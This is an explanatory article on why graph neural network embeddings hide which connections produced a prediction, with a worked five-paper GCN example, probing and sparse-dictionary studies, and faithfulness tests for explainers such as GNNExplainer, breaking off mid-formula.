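# Interpretability of graph neural network embeddings, and what attention and graph transformers add

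## Graphs, message passing and node embeddings

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about items from their attributes and their connections. A bank can use one to flag a suspicious login, and a library can use one to sort research papers by topic from their words and citations. The model turns each account or paper into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, that blends its own attributes with those of the items it is connected to. The model then computes its prediction from that vector, so the prediction does not show which connections led to it. One proposed remedy is attention, which computes an explicit weight for each connection.

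*Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scores online sessions at the US bank Capital One for the risk that an intruder has taken over the account. The model links an earlier session to a later one when the two share an account, a device or an internet address, which gives a graph of more than 100 million sessions and about a billion links. High-scoring sessions would require extra verification. The bank's production model, which scores each session alone, reached an AUC of 79.8 (the chance, in per cent, that a random fraudulent session scores above a random legitimate one). The graph model reached 82.3, and 84.5 when it also received the known fraud labels of earlier linked sessions.

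Other companies use such models in live systems. *Grad* (2025) reports that a new graph model reached an AUC of 93.3 in an online test at WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service, against 78.0 and 80.3 for two models already in service. The Chinese shopping and delivery platform Meituan ran the graph model from *PromoGuardian* (2025) in production for a week to find users who abuse promotions. In weather forecasting, the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction put a global model based on Google DeepMind's GraphCast into operation in December 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. GraphCast is a graph neural network with around 37 million parameters, as AWS notes in its registry of open data.

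Scientists have been slower to move from trials to real data. In *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, Jespersen (2026) found that only one in six articles outside instrumentation applies these models to observations rather than to simulations alone. Jespersen also argues that graph neural networks are more interpretable than other deep-learning architectures because their workings are physically intuitive. Whether that holds for a particular prediction depends on how the model computes its output from the graph.

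### A graph of five papers

A graph consists of nodes, which stand for things, and edges, which stand for relations between them. In a graph of five research papers, for example, the papers are the nodes and the citations are the edges. Paper 2 cites paper 1, paper 3 cites papers 1 and 2, paper 4 cites paper 3, and paper 5 cites paper 4. Citations have a direction, but Kipf and Welling (2016) ignored it in their experiments on citation data in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, and this example does too. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has.

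Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes the node itself. In the example, the two features are whether the paper contains the word "neural" and whether it contains "genetic". The topic in the last column is the label a model should predict.

| Paper | Features (neural, genetic) | Neighbours | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2, 3 | neural networks |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1, 3 | neural networks |
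| 3 | (1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 | neural networks |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 3, 5 | genetic algorithms |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 4 | genetic algorithms |

A computer stores this as two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if papers $i$ and $j$ are neighbours, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per paper.

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&0\\ 0&1\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

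Cora, a citation data set used in much of this literature, has the same form but is larger, with 2,708 papers, 1,433 word features and seven topics.

### The message-passing update

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier graph models were variants of one procedure, which they called message passing. Every node starts with its features as its embedding, so $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$. Each layer of the network then updates all the embeddings at once:

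$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\Big(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in N(i)} \psi\big(h_i^{(\ell)}, h_j^{(\ell)}, e_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

The formula has three steps. For each neighbour $j$ in the neighbourhood $N(i)$, the function $\psi$ computes a message from the two nodes' current embeddings and any features $e_{ij}$ of the edge. The operation $\bigoplus$, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum, combines the messages into one vector regardless of their order. The function $\phi$ then computes the node's new embedding from that vector and its current embedding. Training sets the parameters of $\psi$ and $\phi$. Every node uses the same two functions, so one trained model can run on graphs of different sizes.

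The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is about the simplest case. A message is the neighbour's embedding times a fixed coefficient, and the aggregation is a sum that includes the node itself:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} c_{ij}\, h_j^{(\ell)} W^{(\ell)}\Big), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ plus one, because each node counts as its own neighbour. The matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the layer's learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The coefficients $c_{ij}$ depend only on the graph, so training does not change them. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2024) points out in *Elucidating Graph Neural Networks, Transformers, and Graph Transformers* that without edges, the update becomes an ordinary neural network layer that treats each node separately.

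### One layer by hand

Paper 1 has two neighbours, so $d_1 = 3$. Likewise $d_2 = 3$ and $d_3 = 4$. The coefficients for paper 1 are therefore $c_{11} = c_{12} = 1/3$ and $c_{13} = 1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.289$, and the weighted sum of features is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0,1) + 0.289\,(1,0) = (0.622,\ 0.333).$$

Next comes the weight matrix. Training would normally set it, but for a hand calculation take

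$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1\\ 1&-1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which makes the first output the sum of the two inputs and the second output their difference. For paper 1 this gives (0.955, 0.289). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone. The same steps for the other papers give the following embeddings.

| Paper | Weighted sum of features | Embedding after one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.622, 0.333) | (0.955, 0.289) |
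| 2 | (0.622, 0.333) | (0.955, 0.289) |
| 3 | (0.539, 0.577) | (1.116, 0) |
| 4 | (0.289, 0.742) | (1.030, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0.908) | (0.908, 0) |

Papers 1 and 2 started with opposite features but now have identical embeddings, because both sums run over the same three papers with the same coefficients. This is useful for classification because paper 2 is about neural networks despite containing the word "genetic", and its neighbours' features offset the misleading word. However, no later step can distinguish the two papers.

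A second layer repeats the procedure on the new embeddings. Paper 1 again combines papers 1, 2 and 3, but the embedding of paper 3 now includes a contribution from paper 4, so paper 1 depends on paper 4 even though no edge connects them. Before the second weight matrix is applied, the weighted sum for paper 1 is (0.959, 0.192). If paper 4 contained "neural" instead of "genetic", the sum would be (0.959, 0.348). Paper 5 can affect paper 1 only from the third layer on. In general, $K$ layers let information travel $K$ steps, and the messages that reach a node along all these routes form its computation tree.

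The extra reach of a second layer can improve accuracy. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a GCN classified 70.8% of nodes correctly with one layer and 79.8% with two, while a network that did not use the graph improved only from 53.1% to 55.9%. But adding more layers does not keep helping. Kipf and Welling got their best results on three citation data sets with two or three layers, and found that plain GCNs with more than seven layers could be difficult to train.

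### From embedding to prediction

The last layer leaves one embedding $z_i$ per node, and a short final function turns it into a prediction. Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*, give minimal versions for the common tasks:

- For a node, the model multiplies the embedding by a learned matrix $\Theta$ and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into one probability per class: $\mathrm{softmax}(\Theta z_i)$.
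- For an edge, it takes the product of two embeddings and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function: $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$.
- For a whole graph, such as a molecule, it adds up the embeddings of all the nodes and classifies the total as it would a single node.

With the one-layer embeddings above, the edge formula gives a probability of 0.73 for papers 1 and 2, which are neighbours, and 0.70 for papers 1 and 5, which are not. A gap this small is unsurprising with hand-picked weights. Training for this task would adjust the weights to move the first probability towards 1 and the second towards 0.

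Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the total loss. Because the loss depends on the weights of every layer, training shapes the embeddings as well as the final function.

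Only nodes with known labels count towards the loss, but message passing uses the features of all nodes. On Cora, Kipf and Welling trained a two-layer GCN with 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, and it classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. The same network without the graph classified 55.1% correctly. They also applied a three-layer GCN with random weights to a social network of 34 karate club members. With no information about the members beyond their connections, it produced embeddings that reflected the club's communities. After 300 training steps with one labelled member per community, straight lines could separate the embeddings of the four communities.

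One constraint applies to all these models. The numbers 1 to 5 in the example are arbitrary, and a different numbering describes the same graph. If the output depended on the numbering, the same molecule could get two different predictions because someone had listed its atoms in a different order. For node predictions the requirement is

$$f(PX,\ PAP^\top) = P f(X, A),$$

where $P$ is any matrix that reorders the nodes. Reordering the input reorders the predictions in the same way and changes nothing else, a property known as permutation equivariance. A prediction for the whole graph must stay exactly the same, which is permutation invariance. Message passing meets the first requirement because all nodes share the same functions and the aggregation ignores order. For the second, as Gilmer and colleagues note, the step that combines the node embeddings must ignore order too.

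### Homophily and heterophily

The correction of paper 2 by its neighbours worked because they had the same topic. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, and heterophily is its absence. The usual measure, edge homophily, is the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same label:

$$h_{\text{edge}} = \frac{|\{(u,v) \in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

In the five-paper graph, four of the five edges join papers on the same topic, so edge homophily is 80%. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) list 81.0% for Cora and 10.8% for Texas, a network of 183 university web pages whose links mostly join pages of different kinds. They warn that the measure can mislead when some classes are much larger than others. If one of two classes contained 90% of the nodes, edges drawn at random would give about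 82%. The two networks still differ widely on a version that adjusts for class sizes, with Cora at 77.1 and Texas at −25.9.

Whether a GCN is worth using depends heavily on homophily. Tanis and colleagues compared models on seven data sets with high homophily and six with low homophily, training on 80% of the labels. On the high-homophily sets, the GCN averaged 85.3% accuracy, against 81.7% for a network that ignored the edges. On the low-homophily sets, the GCN fell to 37.7%, while the network that ignored the edges reached 55.0%. Averaging over neighbours of other classes blurred the differences between classes in the node features. GraphSAGE, a message-passing model that keeps a node's own vector separate from the summary of its neighbours, reached 56.7% on the low-homophily sets, barely above the network that ignored the edges. These data sets were also harder in other ways, and some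 were very small, so comparing models within each group is more informative than comparing results between groups.

Fraud detection combines both situations. Linked sessions helped at Capital One, but Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, notes that fraudsters often attach their accounts to legitimate ones for cover, and averaging over those neighbours then erases the signal. Edges can also fail to help for other reasons, such as a change in the data over time. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) tested graph models on Elliptic, a data set of Bitcoin transactions, and kept all transactions from the test period out of training. The best single model was a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that used only each transaction's raw features. Its F1 score, which balances missed fraud against false alarms, was 0.821, and every graph model scored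 lower. A graph model can have many connections available and gain little from them. If it flags an account mainly because of the account's own features, a list of influential connections would be the wrong explanation.

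## Why an embedding does not show which relations produced it

A graph model computes its prediction from an embedding, but four features of message passing make it hard to tell from the embedding which connections produced that prediction. The model adds node features and connections into the same sums, uses a single edge several times, writes the result in coordinates that have no fixed meaning, and weakens information that travels far. Some of these steps destroy information permanently, while others only make it hard to find.

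### Features and connections in one sum

In the five-paper example, papers 1 and 2 had the same embedding after one layer. Before the weight matrix was applied, both had a total of 0.622 for the word "neural". For paper 1, 0.333 of this came from its own text and 0.289 from paper 3. Paper 2 does not contain the word, and its 0.622 came from papers 1 and 3. The embedding holds the total without the split, so it does not show which paper uses the word and which only has neighbours that do.

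The sum also does not show which neighbour contributed which features. Suppose a node in a GCN has two neighbours of equal degree, one with features (1, 0) and the other with features (0, 1). Swapping the two neighbours' features does not change the node's embedding after one layer, because both neighbours have the same coefficient in the sum.

Some ways of combining neighbours lose more information than others. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared the common choices in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, which includes the following example.

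| Aggregation | Neighbours (1,0), (0,1) | Neighbours (1,0), (1,0), (0,1), (0,1) | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | the number of neighbours of each kind |
| Mean | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | the proportions of each kind |
| Maximum | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | the kinds that occur at all |

Once a model has averaged its neighbours' features, no later calculation can recover whether there were two neighbours or four. This can leave the model no better than guessing. On two data sets of graphs from the forum Reddit, Xu and colleagues gave every node the same feature, so that only the connections could distinguish the graphs. A model that summed classified 92.4% and 57.5% of the graphs correctly, while a version that averaged scored 50.0% and 20.0%, the chance levels for two and five classes. On six of their seven other data sets, however, the two versions were within two percentage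 points of each other. Averaging loses little when node features are varied and rarely repeat, as with the word lists of research papers.

Different neighbourhoods can also have the same plain sum. Neighbours (2, 0) and (0, 2) add up to (2, 2), and so do two neighbours with features (1, 1). Xu and colleagues proved that if the possible features form a countable set, such as the whole numbers, there is a function that gives every neighbourhood of limited size its own total when applied to each neighbour's features before summing. Their graph isomorphism network (GIN) learns such a function with a small neural network. If the features can be any real numbers, a node needs as many different aggregations as it has neighbours, according to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021). For example, neighbours with values 1 and 3 have the same sum as neighbours with values 2 and 2, so the model needs a second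 aggregation, such as the sum of squares (10 and 8), to separate them.

Even when a total is unique to one combination of neighbours' features, recovering those features requires inverting the function that the model learned. The result would list the features without showing which neighbour had which.

### The Weisfeiler-Leman limit

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, from 1968, sets a limit on which graphs message passing can tell apart. It checks whether two graphs differ in more than the numbering of their nodes. Every node starts with a label. In each round, every node gets a new label based on its old label and the collection of its neighbours' labels, and different combinations always produce different new labels. If the two graphs' collections of labels ever differ, the graphs have different structures. If the collections keep matching, the test is inconclusive.

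Xu and colleagues proved that whenever a message-passing model gives two graphs different embeddings, the Weisfeiler-Leman test also distinguishes them. The model can match the test if it has enough layers and each of its steps maps different inputs to different outputs.

Neither the test nor the model can distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles if all nodes have the same features. Every node in both graphs then has two neighbours that look exactly like itself. All the nodes therefore get the same new label in every round of the test. They also get the same embedding in every layer of the model, whatever its weights, so no analysis of those embeddings could reveal which graph they came from.

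Such cases are uncommon in practice. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) notes that the test can distinguish most graphs in common benchmark data sets. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde adds that a model can exceed the limit if its input includes numbers that mark each node's position. So for most real data, different graphs can have different embeddings, and the difficulty is working back from the embedding to the graph.

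### The computation tree

In a model with more than one layer, a node's features can reach a target node by several routes. The target's computation tree shows every message that reaches it. The target is the root, its neighbours are one level below, their neighbours are below them, and so on, with one level below the root for each layer of the model. A node appears in the tree once for each route its messages take to the target.

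These trees grow quickly. With up to 10 neighbours per node and three layers, the tree has up to

$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$$

positions. If each node also counts as its own neighbour, as in a GCN, the number rises to 1,464. The graph can be far smaller than the tree. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, give an example in which the three-layer tree has 24 positions while the target has only 9 three-hop neighbours.

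In the five-paper graph, a two-layer GCN gives paper 1 a tree of 14 positions, and just four papers fill all of them. If we ignore the weight matrices and ReLU, paper 3's features reach paper 1 by three routes.

| Route | Product of coefficients | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| paper 3 → paper 1 → paper 1 | 0.289 × 0.333 | 0.096 |
| paper 3 → paper 2 → paper 1 | 0.289 × 0.333 | 0.096 |
| paper 3 → paper 3 → paper 1 | 0.250 × 0.289 | 0.072 |

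The final sum, 0.265, does not show how much each route contributed. The edge between papers 1 and 3 is part of the first route in layer one and the last route in layer two. In layer two it also carries features that paper 3 has collected from papers 1, 2 and 4, so no single term in the calculation is the effect of that edge. Deleting the edge and measuring the change does not isolate its effect either, because the deletion lowers the degrees of papers 1 and 3, which changes the coefficients on their other edges.

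The same thing happens in trained models. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows the tree of one node in a two-layer model trained on synthetic data about the spread of an infection. A direct neighbour appears three times and the edge from that neighbour to the target appears twice, while a node two steps away appears once. Edges near the target generally appear more often in the tree, so a score that counts each edge once can understate their role.

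### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

Suppose an analyst wanted only to know what an embedding contains, whatever its origin. Reading the numbers one at a time would still be unreliable. The final step of a node classifier multiplies the embedding $z$ by a learned matrix $\Theta$. For any rotation $R$,

$$(\Theta R^\top)(R z) = \Theta z,$$

because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. A programmer could rotate all the final embeddings, build the reverse rotation into $\Theta$, and get exactly the same predictions.

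Paper 1 has the embedding (0.955, 0.289), and a classifier with the weights (1, 2) gives it a score of 0.955 + 2 × 0.289 = 1.533. Rotating both the embedding and the weights by 45 degrees changes them to (0.471, 0.880) and (−0.707, 2.121), but the score is still 1.533.

For this paper, the rotated version is easier to interpret. The weight matrix had turned the totals for "neural" and "genetic" into their sum and difference, and the rotation turns these back into the two totals, each multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. But a loss that depends only on the predictions is the same for both versions, so training on that loss does not favor the one that is easier to interpret.

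This freedom has limits inside the network. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation before it changes the result in a way that the next layer generally cannot undo. The step that combines node embeddings into a graph embedding also matters. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) trained models on chains of 20 nodes and gradually changed this step from a mean, which treats all directions alike, towards a maximum. As they did, the directions representing particular classes aligned more closely with single coordinates. The researchers attribute this to a maximum-like step giving larger training updates to coordinates that are already large. A designer can thus make individual coordinates more meaningful, though the effect became less regular when the model had fewer coordinates than classes to represent.

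### Over-smoothing and over-squashing

Message passing can also lose information through over-smoothing, in which node embeddings become more alike as the number of layers grows. The table below shows this effect with repeated averaging. Each layer replaces a paper's value for "neural" with the unweighted mean of its own value and its neighbours' values.

| Paper | Start | After 2 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
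|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.611 | 0.491 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.491 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.542 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.439 | 0.464 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.419 | 0.462 |

After two layers, the values still separate the papers on neural networks from those on genetic algorithms. After 20 layers, all five papers have almost the same value, close to an average that gives more weight to papers with more neighbours.

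Trained networks do more than average neighbouring embeddings, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that over-smoothing is not inevitable. They passed the Cora citation data through several kinds of network and added up the squared differences between neighbouring embeddings. In a GCN, this total fell sharply as the number of layers increased, but grew sharply when they doubled the weight matrices. After they corrected for the overall size of the embeddings, the total hardly changed, which suggests that the GCN was mostly rescaling its embeddings. In a GIN, the uncorrected total grew even without doubled weights. Some smoothing can also help a classifier, because the classes remain easy to separate if the embeddings of each class converge to a different point.

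Over-squashing is a different kind of loss, in which a growing number of messages has to fit into a vector of fixed length. This weakens the influence of individual distant nodes. Suppose every node averages over 10 neighbours, and only one route leads to the target from a node three steps away. Changing that node's feature by 1 changes the target's value by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the node is six steps away, the change is one millionth.

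Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica recommend dropping the word "over-squashing" because researchers use it for two problems. The first is a computational bottleneck, a computation tree with too many positions, which can arise after a single layer at a node with very many neighbours. The second is a topological bottleneck, a narrow passage in the graph itself, such as one edge between two large groups. A square grid has no narrow passage, but its computation trees still grow quickly. The distinction matters for repairs because adding edges can widen a narrow passage but also adds branches to the computation tree.

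Weak influence is a smaller problem for explanation than mixing. If a distant node changes the output by one millionth, an explanation can leave it out without misrepresenting the model, even if a better model would have relied on that node. But mixing and repetition can hide relations that strongly affected the prediction.

### Probing for known properties

Researchers can still analyze embeddings with a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the embeddings of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) describes the procedure for molecules. The researcher runs molecules through the trained network, records the output of a layer, such as the second, and pairs each output with a known fact, such as whether the molecule contains an aromatic ring. If the probe predicts the fact well on new molecules, this is evidence that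 the second layer encodes it. A computer can calculate many such facts from the molecules themselves, so data for probes is easy to collect.

Probes can also target the graph's structure. *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning* (2024) proposes probes for how central a node is, how far apart two nodes are, and what kind of subgraph surrounds them. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) favours linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the coordinates, because a more complex probe might compute a property that the network does not use.

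In the five-paper example, a simple linear probe that takes half the sum of the two coordinates gives 0.622 for papers 1 and 2, which is exactly their total for "neural". For paper 5 it gives 0.454, although the true total is zero, because ReLU set to zero a negative coordinate that the probe needed. Even where the probe works, it recovers only the total, so it cannot separate a paper's own words from its neighbours' words. No probe could recover the number of neighbours from a mean that had discarded it.

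A successful probe can also respond to features other than the one it was trained to detect, because a network can store several features along overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this superposition and demonstrates it in small ReLU networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. It leaves open how far the result applies to real networks.

Pertl and colleagues looked for superposition in graph models. They generated graphs by joining rings of three to six nodes with short paths. The paths gave the nodes different degrees, which avoided the symmetry that makes the Weisfeiler-Leman test fail. Each node's only feature was its degree. One label required a three-node and a six-node ring, and the other required a four-node and a five-node ring. For each architecture, they trained 250 three-layer models with 16 coordinates per node, then fitted a linear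 probe for each ring size.

The embeddings had sixteen coordinates, more than enough for four separate directions. Yet in 87.8% of the GCNs that averaged node embeddings into a graph embedding, at least two of the four probes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value (1 means the same or exactly opposite directions). The share was 44.4% for GIN and 64.1% for models with attention. Triangles usually overlapped with four-node rings, and five-node rings with six-node rings. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to message passing, since detectors for rings of similar size share many short routes through the graph. Two probes labelled "triangle" and "four-node ring" may therefore largely measure one shared quantity. Many of the models were still highly accurate, because their final steps could separate ring sizes that the node embeddings did not.

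### Concepts from clusters and groups of coordinates

A probe tests only for properties its designer chose, whereas concept discovery searches the embeddings for recurring patterns, which people then interpret. For example, researchers can cluster nodes with similar embeddings and inspect the parts of the graph around them. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) builds clustering into the model. A softmax turns each node embedding into degrees of membership in a fixed number of concepts, and the model then groups nodes into subgraphs and gives each subgraph an importance score. Each coordinate has a definite role because softmax acts on particular coordinates, so a rotation would change the memberships. A person still has to decide whether a concept corresponds to anything recognisable.

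Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, in *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, searched for concepts in already trained models. They trained a three-layer GCN with 20 coordinates per layer on each of three sets of molecules. In every layer, they looked for groups of coordinates that tended to be positive together in molecules of one predicted class. For each group, they built a small molecular graph whose embedding matched it as closely as possible.

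Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested the groups by hiding parts of the molecules. On data about which molecules cause mutations, hiding the atoms at which a group was active lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.582 on average. Hiding the atoms chosen by three post-hoc explainers, which analyse a trained model from outside, lowered it by 0.157 to 0.260. The groups did worse than two of the explainers in the reverse test, which kept only the chosen atoms. The probability fell by 0.237 for the groups, against 0.140 and 0.157 for those two explainers. On another data set, Aids, it fell by 0.767, against less than 0.04 for the same two. The groups mark atoms that the prediction depends on, but Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues conclude that one group alone is not enough to classify a molecule.

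The small graphs built to represent the groups preserved predictions better in most comparisons. However, for each molecule the researchers picked the graph with the best trade-off on the two hiding tests and then reported its results on those same tests, which favours their method.

### Sparse dictionaries in a weather model

If features share coordinates, it may help to express each embedding in terms of a longer list of directions. A sparse autoencoder learns such a list, or dictionary, and approximates each embedding as a combination of just a few entries:

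$$v_i \approx W\alpha_i + b, \qquad \|\alpha_i\|_0 \le k.$$

The columns of $W$ are the dictionary entries, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\alpha_i$ contains the strength of each entry at node $i$. At most $k$ of these strengths can be nonzero.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied this method to the weather model GraphCast. GraphCast covers the globe with 40,962 nodes, and each of its 16 message-passing layers gives every node an embedding of 512 numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette ran the model on 40 years of weather data and trained dictionaries on the embeddings from layer 8. One dictionary had 4,096 entries, of which at most 32 could be active at a node.

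One dictionary entry tracked tropical cyclones. A probe that used only this entry to predict whether a cyclone was present at a node reached an F1 score of 0.48 out of a possible 1, while the best single coordinate of the original embedding reached 0.01. The gap is probably too large to be explained by the dictionary's eight times as many candidates alone. However, the comparison tested only one coordinate at a time, and a linear probe on all 512 coordinates together would be a harder test.

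MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the entry's strength inside the model while it forecast Hurricane Ida over ten days. The forecast storm was stronger when they increased it and weaker when they decreased it. Except at the largest increase, the storm kept roughly its original path and weakened over land, and for moderate changes its winds and pressure stayed in physical balance. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the model's output depends on the entry.

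The evidence for other entries is weaker. Two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs, but MacMillan and Ouellette showed only a correlation. A dictionary trained on a GraphCast with random weights also contained entries with daily and yearly cycles, so such cycles can come from the weather data even if the model has learned nothing. Some entries in the trained model's dictionary followed the layout of its grid instead of the weather.

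The dictionary covers only node embeddings. GraphCast also updates an embedding for each of its 327,660 edges, and these also carry information between layers. Recording them would have taken roughly ten times as much storage, so MacMillan and Ouellette left them out. The cyclone entry therefore shows what GraphCast represents at a node over the Gulf of Mexico, but not which neighbouring nodes' messages produced that representation.

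## What makes an explanation of a graph model correct

An embedding does not show which relations produced a prediction, so researchers usually explain a graph model by changing its input and recording how the output changes. This gives them a list of the edges, nodes or features that affected the output most. They can judge the list by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model's output depends on, or by its plausibility, meaning how closely it matches what people expect, regardless of what the model did.

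*DT+GNN* (2022), which describes a graph model built from readable decision trees, includes an example where a plausible explanation would be unfaithful. Each graph in one data set contains either a house-shaped group of nodes or a ring, and the model has to predict which. It can do this by checking only for a house and predicting "ring" whenever it finds none. For a graph with a ring, most people would expect the explanation to highlight the ring, but that would misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

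Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, express unfaithfulness as a number. They treat an explanation as a forecast of how the output will respond to small changes in the input, and take the average squared error of that forecast:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\big(\Phi^\top \epsilon - (F(x) - F(x-\epsilon))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\epsilon$ is a small random change to it, $F$ is the model's output and $\Phi$ is the list of importance scores. If an edge has a score of 0.4, halving its weight should lower the output by 0.2. If the output falls by only 0.05, the squared error is 0.0225.

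### Sufficiency and necessity

When an explanation is a set of edges without scores, two simpler tests apply. The set is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from those edges alone. It is necessary if the prediction changes when those edges are missing. Let $p(G)$ be the probability of the originally predicted class on the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation. The usual measures are

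$$\text{Fid-} = p(G) - p(S), \qquad \text{Fid+} = p(G) - p(G \setminus S),$$

averaged over many predictions. A good explanation has a Fid- near zero and a large Fid+. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing explainers of node classification, uses both, and some versions count changed labels instead of changes in probability. The two hiding tests that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues ran on molecules follow the same idea.

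In the five-paper graph, for example, paper 2's text contains "genetic", but its neighbours, papers 1 and 3, both contain "neural". After one GCN layer, paper 2's totals are 0.622 for "neural" and 0.333 for "genetic". If the model multiplies the difference by 4 and applies the sigmoid function, it gives a probability of 0.760 that the paper is about neural networks. The table shows three possible explanations, with the GCN's coefficients recalculated after every deletion.

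| Explanation | Probability with only these edges | Fid- | Probability without these edges | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1–2 | 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.358 | 0.403 |
| Edge 2–3 | 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.409 | 0.351 |
| Both edges | 0.874 | −0.113 | 0.018 | 0.742 |

Each edge is necessary, since removing it pushes the probability below one half and changes the predicted topic. The two edges are sufficient only together. The negative Fid- means the model gives the predicted topic a higher probability on the fragment than on the full graph. Part of this increase comes from the deletion itself, which raises the coefficients of papers 1 and 3 from 0.333 and 0.289 to 0.408.

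The two tests can also give opposite answers. Suppose a model assigns a molecule to a class if it contains group A or group B, and a particular molecule contains both. Removing either group changes nothing, so each has a Fid+ of zero, although each is sufficient. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, used this kind of case to argue against removal tests, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

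Other edges matter mainly in combination. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a nitro group in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*. The group is a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms, and its effect on a prediction can exceed the sum of the effects of its separate bonds. Their method sorts the nodes into clusters around well-connected nodes and removes whole clusters as well as the edges between them. But the clusters depend only on the graph's connections, so edges that the model uses together can end up in different clusters.

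### GNNExplainer step by step

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the best-known post-hoc explainer for graph models. It looks for a small set of edges that is sufficient for one prediction. For a node, it works as follows:

1. Collect all nodes and edges that appear in the node's computation tree.
2. Give each edge an adjustable number and apply the sigmoid function to get a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 0 removes the edge, 1 leaves it unchanged, and values in between weaken it.
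3. Run the trained model on the masked graph and calculate a loss.
4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent for 100 to 300 steps, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Discard the edges with low mask values and keep the connected piece that contains the node.

The mask makes the search feasible because gradient descent can optimise it without testing every subset of edges one by one. A neighbourhood with only 20 edges has more than a million subsets.

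Ying and colleagues derive the loss from mutual information, which measures how much the subgraph $G_S$ reduces uncertainty about the prediction $Y$:

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is constant because the model is already trained, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model least uncertain. In practice the method minimises a simpler loss, which in its main terms is

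$$L(M) = -\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \lambda \sum_{j,k} \sigma(M_{jk}).$$

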